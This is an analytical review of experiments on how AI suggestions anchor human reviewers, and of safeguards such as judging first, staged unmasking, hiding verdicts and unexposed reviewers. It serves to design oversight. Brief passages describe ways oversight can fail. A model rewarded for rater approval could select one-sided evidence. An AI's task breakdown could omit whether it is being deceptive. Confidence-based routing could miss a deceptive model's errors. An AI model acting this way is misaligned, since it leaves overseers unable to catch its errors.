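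It is not certain why the procedure works. Mussweiler and Strack think it brings neglected evidence to mind. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* discusses two other possibilities, that people may split the difference between the two positions or may feel less certain and move toward the middle of the scale. Either would make judgments more moderate, which helps only when the right answer is moderate. A rater who was right to give an outstanding answer a 9 might lower the score to a 7.

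Siebert and Siebert tested the procedure on information that people knew to be false. They asked 366 people whether risk-taking firefighters do better at their jobs, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Participants then read a study reporting that risk-takers do better, and afterwards learned that the experimenters had invented it. The average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55 and fell only to 5.10 after the retraction, so about two-thirds of the shift remained.

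The experimenters then tried four follow-ups. The table covers the 251 people whose opinions had clearly risen and stayed up after the retraction.

| Follow-up | Average distance above original opinion |
|---|---|
| Unrelated questionnaire | 1.19 |
| Lesson about belief perseverance | 0.76 |
| Writing at least three arguments for the opposite view | 0.78 |
| Reading three arguments for the opposite view | −0.12 (not statistically reliable) |

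Writing arguments and learning about the bias each removed about a third of the remaining shift. Reading ready-made arguments removed all of it, perhaps because they were better than the ones people came up with themselves. (Choosing people whose opinions had risen probably exaggerates all four distances, since some of them will have given an unusually low answer at the start. It shouldn't favour one follow-up over another.)

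The apparent cure in the last row could be the result of two influences that happened to cancel out. The ready-made arguments may have persuaded people of the opposite view, and stronger ones might have pushed them well below their original opinions. Researchers could test this by giving the same arguments to people who had never read the false study. If those people's opinions also fell by about 1.3 points, the arguments would be a second influence rather than a remedy for the first.

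The same problem would arise in AI oversight, where at any large scale another AI would probably have to supply the arguments. The reviewer would then have two suggestions to weigh, as in an AI debate. That may well be better than having one, but only if the second AI's arguments are good. None of these experiments on arguing the opposite used an AI's advice, so we also don't know how well the procedure would work against a fluent and detailed critique.

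### Paying people to be right

Reviewers might resist bad suggestions if mistakes cost them money. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The experimenters chose these questions because their AI nearly always got them wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

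Payment helped people override the AI. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, payment doubled the share of questions that people got right, from 7 to 14 per cent. But people without the AI got 27 per cent right, paid or unpaid. Payment also slightly raised the share of "I don't know" answers, by about 6 percentage points with the AI and 5 without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would have less effect on people with the AI, but found no sign of this. The effect of the AI remained nearly intact, with paid participants saying "I don't know" to 7 per cent of the questions with the AI and 39 per cent without it.

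Under these rules, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Paid participants with the AI got 14 per cent of the questions right and about 79 per cent wrong, so over six questions they would have lost on average

$$6 \times 10 \times (0.79 - 0.14) = 39 \text{ cents}$$

Paid participants without the AI would have lost about 4 cents.

In the two paid experiments where people could choose whether to consult the AI, they did so less often when money was at stake. In one, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 out of six questions, down from 5.3. Some of the benefit in those experiments may have come from people not seeing the advice, and that part would not help a reviewer whose screen always shows it.

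Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who followed the AI could not have been delegating sensibly, because it was almost always wrong. Collins's objection applies here too, since participants who assumed that an AI would know about films had a reason to trust it.

The experiments don't show whether the AI's answer still influenced people who overrode it, but the existing data might help answer this. Researchers could compare the colours named by everyone who rejected the AI's colour for the turtle with those named by people who had no AI. They would have to allow for the possibility that people who override an AI know more about films.

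The evidence on whether incentives reduce anchoring is mixed. Mussweiler and Strack report that offering a prize for the best estimate did not reduce the effect in Wilson's experiments, but that Kruglanski and Freund reduced it by making people more concerned about being evaluated. They suggest that the results differed because Wilson's participants could not have found the right answer however hard they tried, while Kruglanski and Freund's could have worked it out from the probabilities they were given. Payment, like a warning, may help mainly by getting people to check, so it may do little where they can't check.

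A company that wants to pay reviewers for accuracy has to know which answers are right. It could mix cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, attach a wrong AI suggestion to some of them, and pay according to the results. It would need to pay more for "I can't tell" than for a wrong answer, or reviewers would have no reason to say it.

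## Does it help to judge before seeing the suggestion?

Warnings, corrections and payments try to change how a reviewer handles a suggestion that is already on the screen. Judging first changes when the suggestion appears. For the rater with the automated grader, the procedure would go like this:

1. The rater reads the chatbot's answer with no AI score in view.
2. The rater enters a mark, say 5, and a reason, such as "ignores half the question". The software locks the entry.
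3. The grader's 9 appears, along with any reasons it gives.
4. The rater keeps the 5 or changes it, and has to give a reason for any change.

The first two steps target the anchoring mechanisms described earlier. The last step makes it harder to drift upwards without noticing, although most of the experiments below omit it.

The idea comes from medicine, where a *cognitive forcing function* is anything that interrupts a quick judgment, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice. In the study, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button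 to see it.

When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time if they saw its suggestion at once, 27 per cent across the three forcing designs, and 49 per cent without the AI. There was no detectable difference among the three designs, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a short wait.

Among people who saw the suggestion at once and did not copy the AI's wrong ingredient, only about 23 per cent of answers were right. With the forcing designs, the figure was about 51 per cent, close to that for people without the AI. The AI also listed the ingredients it had recognised, and when it was wrong, the right one was missing from the list. People who rejected its choice may have looked for another on that list. But about a quarter of all answers were wrong but did not copy the AI, with or without a forcing design, so these errors may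 have come from people who were bad at the task or not trying.

### Trainee teachers and misleading advice

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) directly tested the order of judging and seeing the recommendation with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios and chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for each. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, based on the inference that this student was not engaged.

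One group answered, saw the AI's recommendation, and answered again. A second group saw the recommendation before answering, and could then reread the scenario and revise their answer. A third group had no AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading, and for each scenario about half of the participants who saw a recommendation got a misleading one. Yan excluded people who rushed or failed an attention check, which left 218 across all three groups. The table shows the final answers of the remaining participants in the first two groups.

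| Advice | Final answer | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Right | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Misleading | Copied the AI's plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Misleading | Wrong in some other way | 20.7% | 16.0% |
| Good | Right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Yan reports these differences as odds ratios. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 53.5 per cent is odds of 1.15 and 37.3 per cent is 0.59. After adjusting for people's earlier performance, Yan found that judging first multiplied the odds of a right answer under misleading advice by 1.91 (95 per cent interval 1.41 to 2.59) and the odds of copying the error by 0.40. The benefit remained when Yan put the excluded participants back in.

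People who judged before seeing misleading advice did about as well as people with no AI, while people who saw the advice first did worse. The comparison with the no-AI group is rough, because that group got a prompt to reread the scenario and the group that judged first did not.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from people accepting bad advice less often. Among answers that did not copy the AI, 72 per cent were right in the group that judged first and 70 per cent in the other group. The two sets of people are not quite comparable, because judging first kept some people from copying who probably would have otherwise. Still, the experiment provides little sign that judging first also helped people who would have rejected the advice anyway, though a small shift in their judgement would not show up in multiple-choice answers.

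Yan could count changes of mind only in the group that judged first. People in that group changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 10.3 per cent of cases after misleading advice, and from a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5 per cent after good advice. First answers should have been about equally accurate whichever kind of advice followed, but reversing only these changes in the final answers gives a first-answer accuracy of 64 per cent before misleading advice and 46 per cent before good advice. Changes in the other direction must account for most of that 18-point gap. Perhaps people sometimes went back to the scenario when bad advice conflicted with their answer, and then found the right one.

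Two weeks later, the participants answered six new questions without AI. Those who had judged first got 47 per cent right, compared with 41 per cent for those who had seen the AI's suggestion first, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### What if the advice is good?

When the advice was good, judging first multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.82, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.13. The difference is not statistically significant, but the result doesn't rule out that judging first lowers accuracy. At the lower end of the interval, accuracy would fall from 66 per cent to about 54 per cent.

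Whether judging first pays off on average depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong in a share *q* of cases, and judging first costs *c* percentage points when the advice is good, then the overall gain in points is

$$16.2\,q - c\,(1-q)$$

If judging first lowers accuracy by 1 point when the AI is right, as observed, it raises overall accuracy whenever the AI is wrong more than about 6 per cent of the time. If the loss were 12 points, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time. The AI in Yan's study was wrong half the time, far more often than most organisations would tolerate.

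Average accuracy may be the wrong goal for an overseer, though, because an overseer is there to catch the AI's errors. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as failing to benefit from good advice, the second threshold falls from 43 per cent to about 7 per cent.

### Right at first, wrong in the end

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result from a legal experiment. In it, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rated the probability that a defendant was guilty as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave its own verdict, which was right in the first two cases but in the third was the opposite of what the witness statements suggested.

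Everyone gave their own judgment with the AI's verdict off the screen and also had to confirm or modify that verdict. One group gave their own judgment first, and the other group reviewed the AI's verdict first. The table shows the case in which the AI was wrong.

| | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment right | 49 (before the AI's verdict) | 28 (after the AI's verdict) |
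| Right when confirming or modifying | 32 | 26 |
| Agreed with the AI | 10 | 15 |
| Chose "medium" | 32 | 35 |

People who judged before seeing the AI's verdict made much better first judgments, but most of that advantage disappeared once they saw the verdict. The remaining difference, 32 people right against 26, was not statistically reliable.

Too few people accepted the AI's wrong verdict to explain the whole decline in right answers. In the group that judged first, the number of right answers fell by 17, but only ten people ended up agreeing with the AI. At least seven people must therefore have changed a right answer to "medium", moving towards the AI's verdict even though they had declined to confirm it.

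This is closer to a test of rejected suggestions than most AI research, and the other group's results fit it. If two-thirds of that group would have been right without the AI, about 50 people would have answered correctly. Only 26 did, and 15 agreed with the AI, so at least nine others apparently moved to "medium", though a gap of that size could be due to chance. Nobody judged twice without seeing a verdict, so some of the seven might have changed their minds anyway. It was also reasonable for people to have some doubt about their own answers, since the AI had been right twice.

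Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 260 people and nine cases, in which people gave their own judgments of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI to guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's verdict put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and those who had seen it put it at 28. When witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. Judging first again did not protect people's decisions from the AI's mistakes once they had seen its verdict. In all three cases where the AI was wrong, 31 per cent of those who judged first decided correctly, compared with 30 per cent of those who saw the verdict first.

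The final screen may explain why judging first protected the trainee teachers' final answers but not these. Yan's participants filled in a new answer, while these participants had to confirm or modify the AI's verdict, which made it the starting point. It may also have mattered that they had not recorded any reasons and that "medium" offered an easy compromise. An experiment could vary these factors one at a time. Until then, it seems safer for a reviewing tool to ask "Do you want to change your 5?" than "Do you want to change the AI's 9?"

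### Is looking first enough?

If the benefit comes from looking at the evidence before the suggestion, people might not need to write anything down. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) tested a similar idea in *Bias by Necessity*. They gave 289 people background information on eight quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi, along with a figure that was clearly too high or too low. Half saw the figure first, and half saw the background information first. Nobody made an estimate until they had seen both.

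Wu and colleagues calculated an index by dividing the distance between each estimate and the misleading figure by the distance between the true value and that figure. An index of 0 means the person repeated the figure, and 1 means their estimate was as far from it as the true value was. The average was 0.51 for people who saw the figure first and 0.68 for people who read the background first. Wu and colleagues report this effect as 0.52 standard deviations, but the averages and spreads they give imply nearly 0.8.

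So reading the background first weakened the figure's influence even though people had not committed to an answer. The forcing experiment with meals is consistent with this, because a 30-second wait helped about as much as recording a decision. However, the figures in the background-reading experiment were arbitrary and did not come from an AI. That experiment also had no group that never saw a figure, so it can't show how much influence remained.

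Judging earlier cases unaided does not replace judging the present one before seeing the suggestion. In Vicente and Matute's tissue task, people who had practiced on other images without the AI still followed its wrong labels later.

### Experts who had already judged the same images

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues also had experts judge each case before seeing the AI's estimate, but two weeks earlier. The 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The weights were 0.57 and 0.41 when the experts had no time limit, and 0.50 and 0.48 when they had a ten-second countdown.

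Making an independent judgment first therefore did not keep the AI's influence small. The weight of 0.44 combines useful and harmful influence, but much of it was probably useful, because the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI. The harm is clearer around 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. The experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches were wrong.

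The AI's estimates also influenced the experts somewhat, though less, when those estimates were further from the truth than the experts' own. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that experts could not fully disregard bad advice even when they probably recognised it. This interpretation goes beyond the evidence, because nobody asked the experts which of the AI's estimates they thought were wrong.

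Some of the AI's apparent influence may be ordinary drift between the experts' first and second estimates. No group judged the images twice without AI, so we don't know how large this drift was. The problem is worse under time pressure, because the experts' unaided estimates were less accurate when they were hurried. That may explain part of the extra weight they seemed to give the AI under the countdown.

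The two-week gap also makes the study a weak test of judging first as a safeguard, because a pathologist may barely remember an image from two weeks ago. A rater who wrote down a 5 and a reason one minute ago can still compare them with the 9.

### Clinging to the first answer

A person's own recorded judgment can also become an anchor. In a master's thesis, *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, Joaquin (2023) gave people accurate algorithmic advice on investment decisions, where people tend to react too little to new information. People who saw the advice before making an estimate were more accurate than those who got no advice, but people who made their own estimate first were not detectably more accurate than the no-advice group, because they stayed too close to their first figure.

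Confidence seems to make people less likely to change their answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 cases, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. This held after allowing for whether the person and the AI were right. Something similar may happen with shopping, where Wang and colleagues found that an AI summary shown after customer reviews often did not change people's opinions.

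Committing to an answer doesn't always have this effect. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment with 130 people, participants who attempted a task before using generative AI did better than those who had AI throughout and those who had none. They also made more use of prompts, which suggests that an early attempt can help people work out what to ask.

In a medical trial, doctors who judged before seeing the AI's opinion did worse on some decisions but not reliably worse overall. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85 per cent on average. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI's opinion and 82 per cent afterwards. The 3-point difference between the two final scores was not statistically reliable. On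 the final diagnosis and next steps, though, doctors who used the AI from the start scored about 9 points higher, a reliable difference.

The doctors' stubbornness may not be the whole reason. Those who judged first had to paste their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but they evidently influenced its analysis. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 29 cases from each group. When the AI had received the doctor's answers, the list it was meant to make independently included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases. When it had not, its list included all three diagnoses given by a doctor in the other group in only 3 per cent of cases.

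The doctors who judged first therefore received a less independent second opinion, and probably a less useful one. They may also have been reassured when it agreed with them, much as the students dating historical events gained confidence from a guess that had already influenced their own. A reviewing tool can avoid this by generating the AI's assessment before the reviewer enters anything and hiding it until the reviewer has finished.

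Judging first can also take longer. Among doctors who followed the instructions, those who judged first spent about 12 minutes on a case, a minute and a half more than the others.

### Keeping the first judgment

In the legal experiment, 66 per cent of people who judged first were right about the misleading case before they saw the AI's verdict, and 43 per cent were right afterwards. An organisation that saved only the final decisions would have lost the more accurate first judgments. Judging first leaves a record of what the person thought before seeing the suggestion, even if it does not protect the final judgment.

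With this record, an organisation can distinguish useful from harmful influence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses such a record to measure how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. A warning that makes people ignore the AI altogether would improve the second measure and worsen the first.

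When raters use a numerical scale, the record also provides the first estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice, which can show small shifts toward the grader's score in raters who overrule it.

Raters' first judgments are also better labels for testing the AI grader, because raters enter them before its scores can sway them and make it look more accurate. Using these labels would avoid the inflated accuracy that GPT-4 showed in Schroeder and colleagues' annotation experiment.

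Even when raters mark an answer before seeing the grader's suggestion, its suggestions on earlier answers can still influence them, as the AI's did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad and happy faces. To detect this, developers could compare the first marks raters gave similar answers before and after they started working with the grader.

Raters might also put little effort into the first mark if they know the AI's score is coming. To discourage this, the tool could end some randomly chosen cases after the first mark, without telling raters in advance which ones. In other cases, it could ask for a second mark without showing the AI's score, to measure how much raters change their marks anyway.

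## Does it help to hide the verdict or add an unexposed reviewer?

Having raters judge first only delays when they see the AI's suggestion. A rater who has written down a 5 can still move towards the grader's 9 once it appears, as people did in Agudo and colleagues' legal experiment. A company could instead leave the 9 off the screen, or send the answer to a second person who never sees it, since people can't be swayed by a number they never learn about. But hiding the AI's work also hides anything useful in it, and an AI's opinion can still reach people indirectly.

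Some evidence suggests that scores are worth hiding. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared an unknown criminal's face with possible matches from a computer search. Each match had a similarity score that supposedly came from the software but was actually random. People thought a face looked more like the criminal's when its score was higher. It was sensible to give the scores some weight, since people had no reason to suspect they were random, but anyone who had seen only the photographs would have avoided the error.

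### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Some parts of an AI's output may be safer to show than others. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Online raters judged whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of repeated runs that reached the same verdict.

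The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, and the fact-checker was right about only 60.5 per cent of them. Ten separate groups of about 72 raters worked under different conditions. One group had no help, one saw the AI's search results, and one saw the search results and the selected quotations. Six groups saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

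| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | No reliable change | No reliable change |

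(The 45 per cent follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.)

The quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but did serious harm when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict on its own did not reliably make raters worse, though the result was close to statistical significance. Every group that received help had read several warnings that the AI could mislead them.

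The harm from verdicts with reasoning is better established than the benefit from quotations. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help with no help, and only quotations produced a statistically significant gain in overall accuracy (p = 0.023). With nine comparisons, one such result could be due to chance. The harm from adding the reasoning and verdict was much less likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

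Whether to show the verdict depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with quotations alone, the reasoning and verdict added about 7 points when the AI was right and cost about 19 when it was wrong. If those figures held elsewhere, showing them would raise average accuracy only when the AI was right more than about 74 per cent of the time:

$$\frac{19}{19 + 7} \approx 0.73$$

(The unrounded figures give 0.74.) An overseer whose main job is to catch the AI's errors would need a higher threshold.

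In a later round, the quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Raters from the same pool had more practice by then, and those without help got 74.1 per cent of the 280 sentences right. Those who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, got only 70.0 per cent right. Perhaps the practised raters could find good evidence themselves, so the AI's verdicts, which were often wrong, were more likely to hurt than help.

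Jain and colleagues did not ask raters whether they had rejected the AI's verdict, so the 45 per cent combines people who accepted it with any who rejected it and were still swayed. Hiding the verdict addresses both problems, but the display still isn't neutral because the AI chooses the quotations. The software checked that each quotation came word for word from a search result, but accurate quotations can still be one-sided. A model that developers reward whenever raters approve its answers might learn to select the evidence that makes those answers look best.

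### Two answers, or part of the question

Another option is to show people more than one answer, so they can't simply accept or reject a single verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy on 122 test questions was 38.3 per cent, compared with 28.4 per cent for people without help and 37.7 per cent for the model.

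Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and only the first increase was statistically reliable. Most of the benefit came from people adopting right answers rather than catching wrong ones. People did no worse with the two answers than without them, even on questions the model got wrong, so this pattern isn't over-reliance in the sense used here, though Xu and colleagues call it that.

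Anyone who sees two competing answers has to reject at least one. Xu and colleagues noticed that participants anchored on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was right. A reviewing tool could therefore show the answers in random order without marking the one the AI prefers. The order would still influence individual reviewers, but it would no longer favour the AI's first choice.

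Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones, nearly nine on average, and pass those it was unsure about to people. The model then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that needed a web search, but it fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. With 122 questions spread over eight datasets, each figure is based on very few questions.

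Delegation did not help at all with detecting deception. Some of these questions asked people to decide whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. The model broke the task into smaller questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, and never included one about whether the AI was being deceptive. An overseer who sees only the parts of a problem that an AI has selected can miss the main issue.

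We can't tell from these results whether hiding the AI's answers helps, because the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the delegation screen. According to the methods section, participants saw the AI's proposed answers to the smaller questions, but according to the results section, they didn't.

### Releasing information in stages

Forensic scientists have a procedure for people who will need potentially misleading information later but don't need it at the start. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. In *Biased and Biasing*, the psychologist Itiel Dror quotes an official review that attributed part of the error to circular reasoning. An examiner who already has a suspect's print can start to find its features in a blurred print from the crime scene.

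*Linear sequential unmasking* is meant to prevent this. As *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes it, the examiner studies the print from the scene and records its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner can then change the first analysis only within limits, and must document any changes.

An expanded version covers other kinds of information. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should always start with the actual evidence, then receive other relevant information in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant it is. A handwriting expert, for example, would study the disputed document before seeing any of the suspect's writing.

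To test whether order matters, researchers need to give groups the same information in different orders. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* describes such a design for deaths from a single gunshot wound. Some participants read the autopsy findings before background information that suggests suicide or homicide, while others read the background first. Everyone gives an opinion after each stage and can't change it later. Any difference in final opinions between the two groups must be due to the order or to chance.

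The closest results for AI advice come from two experiments, one by Yan and one by Agudo and colleagues, in which people made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. The results were mixed. Neither experiment restricted later changes as sequential unmasking does, so that restriction might help where recording a first judgment alone did not.

The procedure can be hard to apply in the field. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on how investigators examine crime scenes, concludes that it is still unclear how to put it into practice there. Investigators usually learn something about a case before they arrive. Reviewing an AI's output should be easier, because software can control what appears on the screen. Suppose a coding agent reports that it has fixed the fault that charged the online shop's customers twice. A staged review might go like this:

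1. The reviewer sees the original problem and the changed code. The software hides the agent's summary, any AI review and other people's comments.
2. The reviewer records whether the change is safe to release, how sure they are, and why. The software locks this entry.
3. The software shows test results and error logs, preferably from tests the agent did not write.
4. It shows specific claims from an AI review, such as "this function can run twice", which the reviewer can check.
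5. It shows the AI's overall verdict last, or not at all.
6. After each stage the reviewer can change their decision, but has to say what new evidence justifies the change. If a reviewer changes their mind after seeing only the verdict, the case goes to someone who has not seen it.

This order shows the reviewer information they can check before opinions they can only take on trust. It can't hide every opinion, because an AI's output may include claims in its own favor. For example, the code might contain a comment that the new version "safely prevents duplicate payments", which the reviewer will read during the first stage. The software could remove comments, but the reviewer may need some of them to understand the code.

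Forensic scientists also use *evidence line-ups*, in which the examiner compares the print from the scene with several people's prints instead of only the suspect's. A similar method might make reviewers less swayed by an AI's claim about where a fault is. If the AI blames `retry_payment`, the software could ask the reviewer to check that function and two others chosen at random, without saying which one the AI named. The reviewer would then have less reason to construct an explanation involving retries. However, they would have to read two extra functions, and no study has yet shown that this works for code.

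### Why the second reviewer should see neither opinion

An *unexposed reviewer* never sees the AI's suggestion or the judgment of anyone who did. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the first rater would have given an answer a 5 but gives it a 6 after rejecting the grader's 9. A second rater, who would also have given a 5, sees only the 6 and moves 30 per cent of the way towards it:

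$$5 + 0.3 \times (6 - 5) = 5.3$$

The second rater never saw the 9, but it still raised their score. The company now has two scores above 5 and may take the second as independent support for the first.

Other people's earlier decisions can influence experts too. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes research in which forensic scientists received information suggesting that a fingerprint match was an error. They were then likely to abandon their own earlier decision that the prints matched.

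The way a company chooses cases can also reveal the AI's opinion. If second reviewers receive only answers on which the first rater and the grader disagreed, they will know that each case is disputed, and may guess why. Mixing in some ordinary cases would reduce what they can infer from the selection. A reviewer who uses the same grader on other days may also have picked up its biases, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, so the safest choice is someone who does not work with that grader.

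In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists served as second readers for the mammograms of 220 women and could see the first reader's marks. The first reader was either one of five other radiologists or a commercial AI system. For each case, the researchers randomly chose which type of first reader to use and whether to tell the second reader which it was.

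The second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first opinions but left the other 233 unchanged. They also overturned 68 correct first opinions. Nobody read the mammograms without seeing a first opinion, so the study can't show how many of the 233 errors a fresh reader would have avoided. Some were probably missed just because the cases were hard.

Sossavi and colleagues found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first opinion came from the AI rather than a colleague, after adjusting for whether that opinion was right. They attribute this mainly to radiologists overturning the AI's false alarms, and conclude that the radiologists examined the AI's opinions more critically than their colleagues' opinions.

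That may be so, but the AI's mistakes may also have been easier to spot. The researchers randomly assigned the source of the first opinion but not the kind of error it contained. Second readers corrected 63 per cent of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcifications, but only 21 per cent of those about benign masses. A fairer comparison would attribute the same wrong mark to the AI in some cases and to a radiologist in others.

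Disclosing at random whether the first reader was an AI or a person gives better evidence about attitudes. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1 per cent of cases when they were told, and in 13.6 per cent when they were not. So if a company has to show a second reviewer the first opinion, it may help to say whether it came from an AI or a person.

Despite the extra scrutiny, final decisions were right less often after an AI's opinion (80.8 per cent) than after a radiologist's (85.0 per cent), because the AI raised more false alarms. Second readers also dismissed 13 marks where the AI had correctly found a cancer. People who are wary of an AI can reject good suggestions along with bad ones. An unexposed reader would at least give the company a separate opinion on those cases.

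### Combining separate judgments by rule

If the reviewer never sees the AI's judgment, someone or something else has to combine the two. A fixed rule can do this without exposing anyone. For example, suppose past cases show that the grader deserves a weight of 0.2. The rater gives a 5, the grader gives a 9, and the software calculates

$$5 + 0.2 \times (9 - 5) = 5.8$$

This counts the grader's score once. If the rater had seen the 9 and moved to 6 before the software applied the same rule, the result would be 6 + 0.2 × (9 − 6), or 6.6. The grader's effective weight would then be 0.4, twice what it should be.

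Such a rule can't reject a score outright. Even if the grader gave the 9 only because it overlooked a missing step in a proof, the software will still give that score a weight of 0.2. One solution is to accept cases where the two judgments agree and send the rest to a person.

Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, tested this on 6,904 photographs of the retina. An AI system and a specialist judged each photograph separately, and a second specialist's judgment decided any disagreement. The second specialist had also judged the photograph without seeing either opinion, so the result was the same as a majority vote of three separate judgments.

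The arrangement needed between 1.02 and 1.11 human readings per photograph, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 when two specialists did the first readings. Accuracy did not differ detectably for diabetic retinopathy or blocked retinal veins. For the third disease, age-related macular degeneration, two of the three combinations found more cases than the specialists alone, but all three produced more false alarms.

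The rule was better at removing the AI's false alarms than at catching cases it had missed. For macular degeneration, specialists corrected 64 to 94 per cent of its false alarms but only 3 to 30 per cent of its misses. When the AI and the first specialist both miss a case, they agree, so nobody checks it again. Baek and colleagues simulated the procedure from stored judgments, and the same specialists had helped to establish the right answers. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the AI.

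An organisation that fears missed cases more than false alarms could investigate whenever either the AI or the reviewer raises a concern. If their errors are independent and each misses 20 per cent of faults, only 4 per cent will escape both. But if each also wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound cases, together they will flag 19 per cent. Sossavi and colleagues mention that such rules have led to many unnecessary recalls in breast screening.

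Another rule uses the AI's judgment when it is confident and a person's when it is not. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent of all 1,918 sentences correctly. Replacing its verdicts on the 280 low-confidence sentences with the majority view of unaided raters raised accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Using raters who had seen the quotations instead raised it to 91.3 per cent.

Some of that last increase may have come from practice, since the raters with quotations worked later and many had done the task before. When Jain and colleagues tested practised raters with and without the quotations, the combined figures were almost the same, at 90.5 and 90.3 per cent. They also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably makes the gains look a little larger than they would be on new sentences.

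This rule works only if the AI's confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' study, combining judgments by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9 per cent, for the AI alone, to 69.3 per cent. On the questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A company using this rule to supervise a deceptive model might therefore send the wrong cases to its reviewers.

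### AI reviewers can start again

When the reviewer is an AI, the suggestion is much easier to remove, because a company can run the model again without the 9, while a person can't forget it. The average difference between runs with and without the suggestion, over enough repetitions, directly measures its influence on the model. No experiment can measure this influence on an individual person in a single case.

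Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with eight models in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Each model scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score. These previous scores were random but always below 4, the pass mark. With the note, seven models gave lower scores on average, by 0.03 points (Llama-3.3-70B) to 0.71 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

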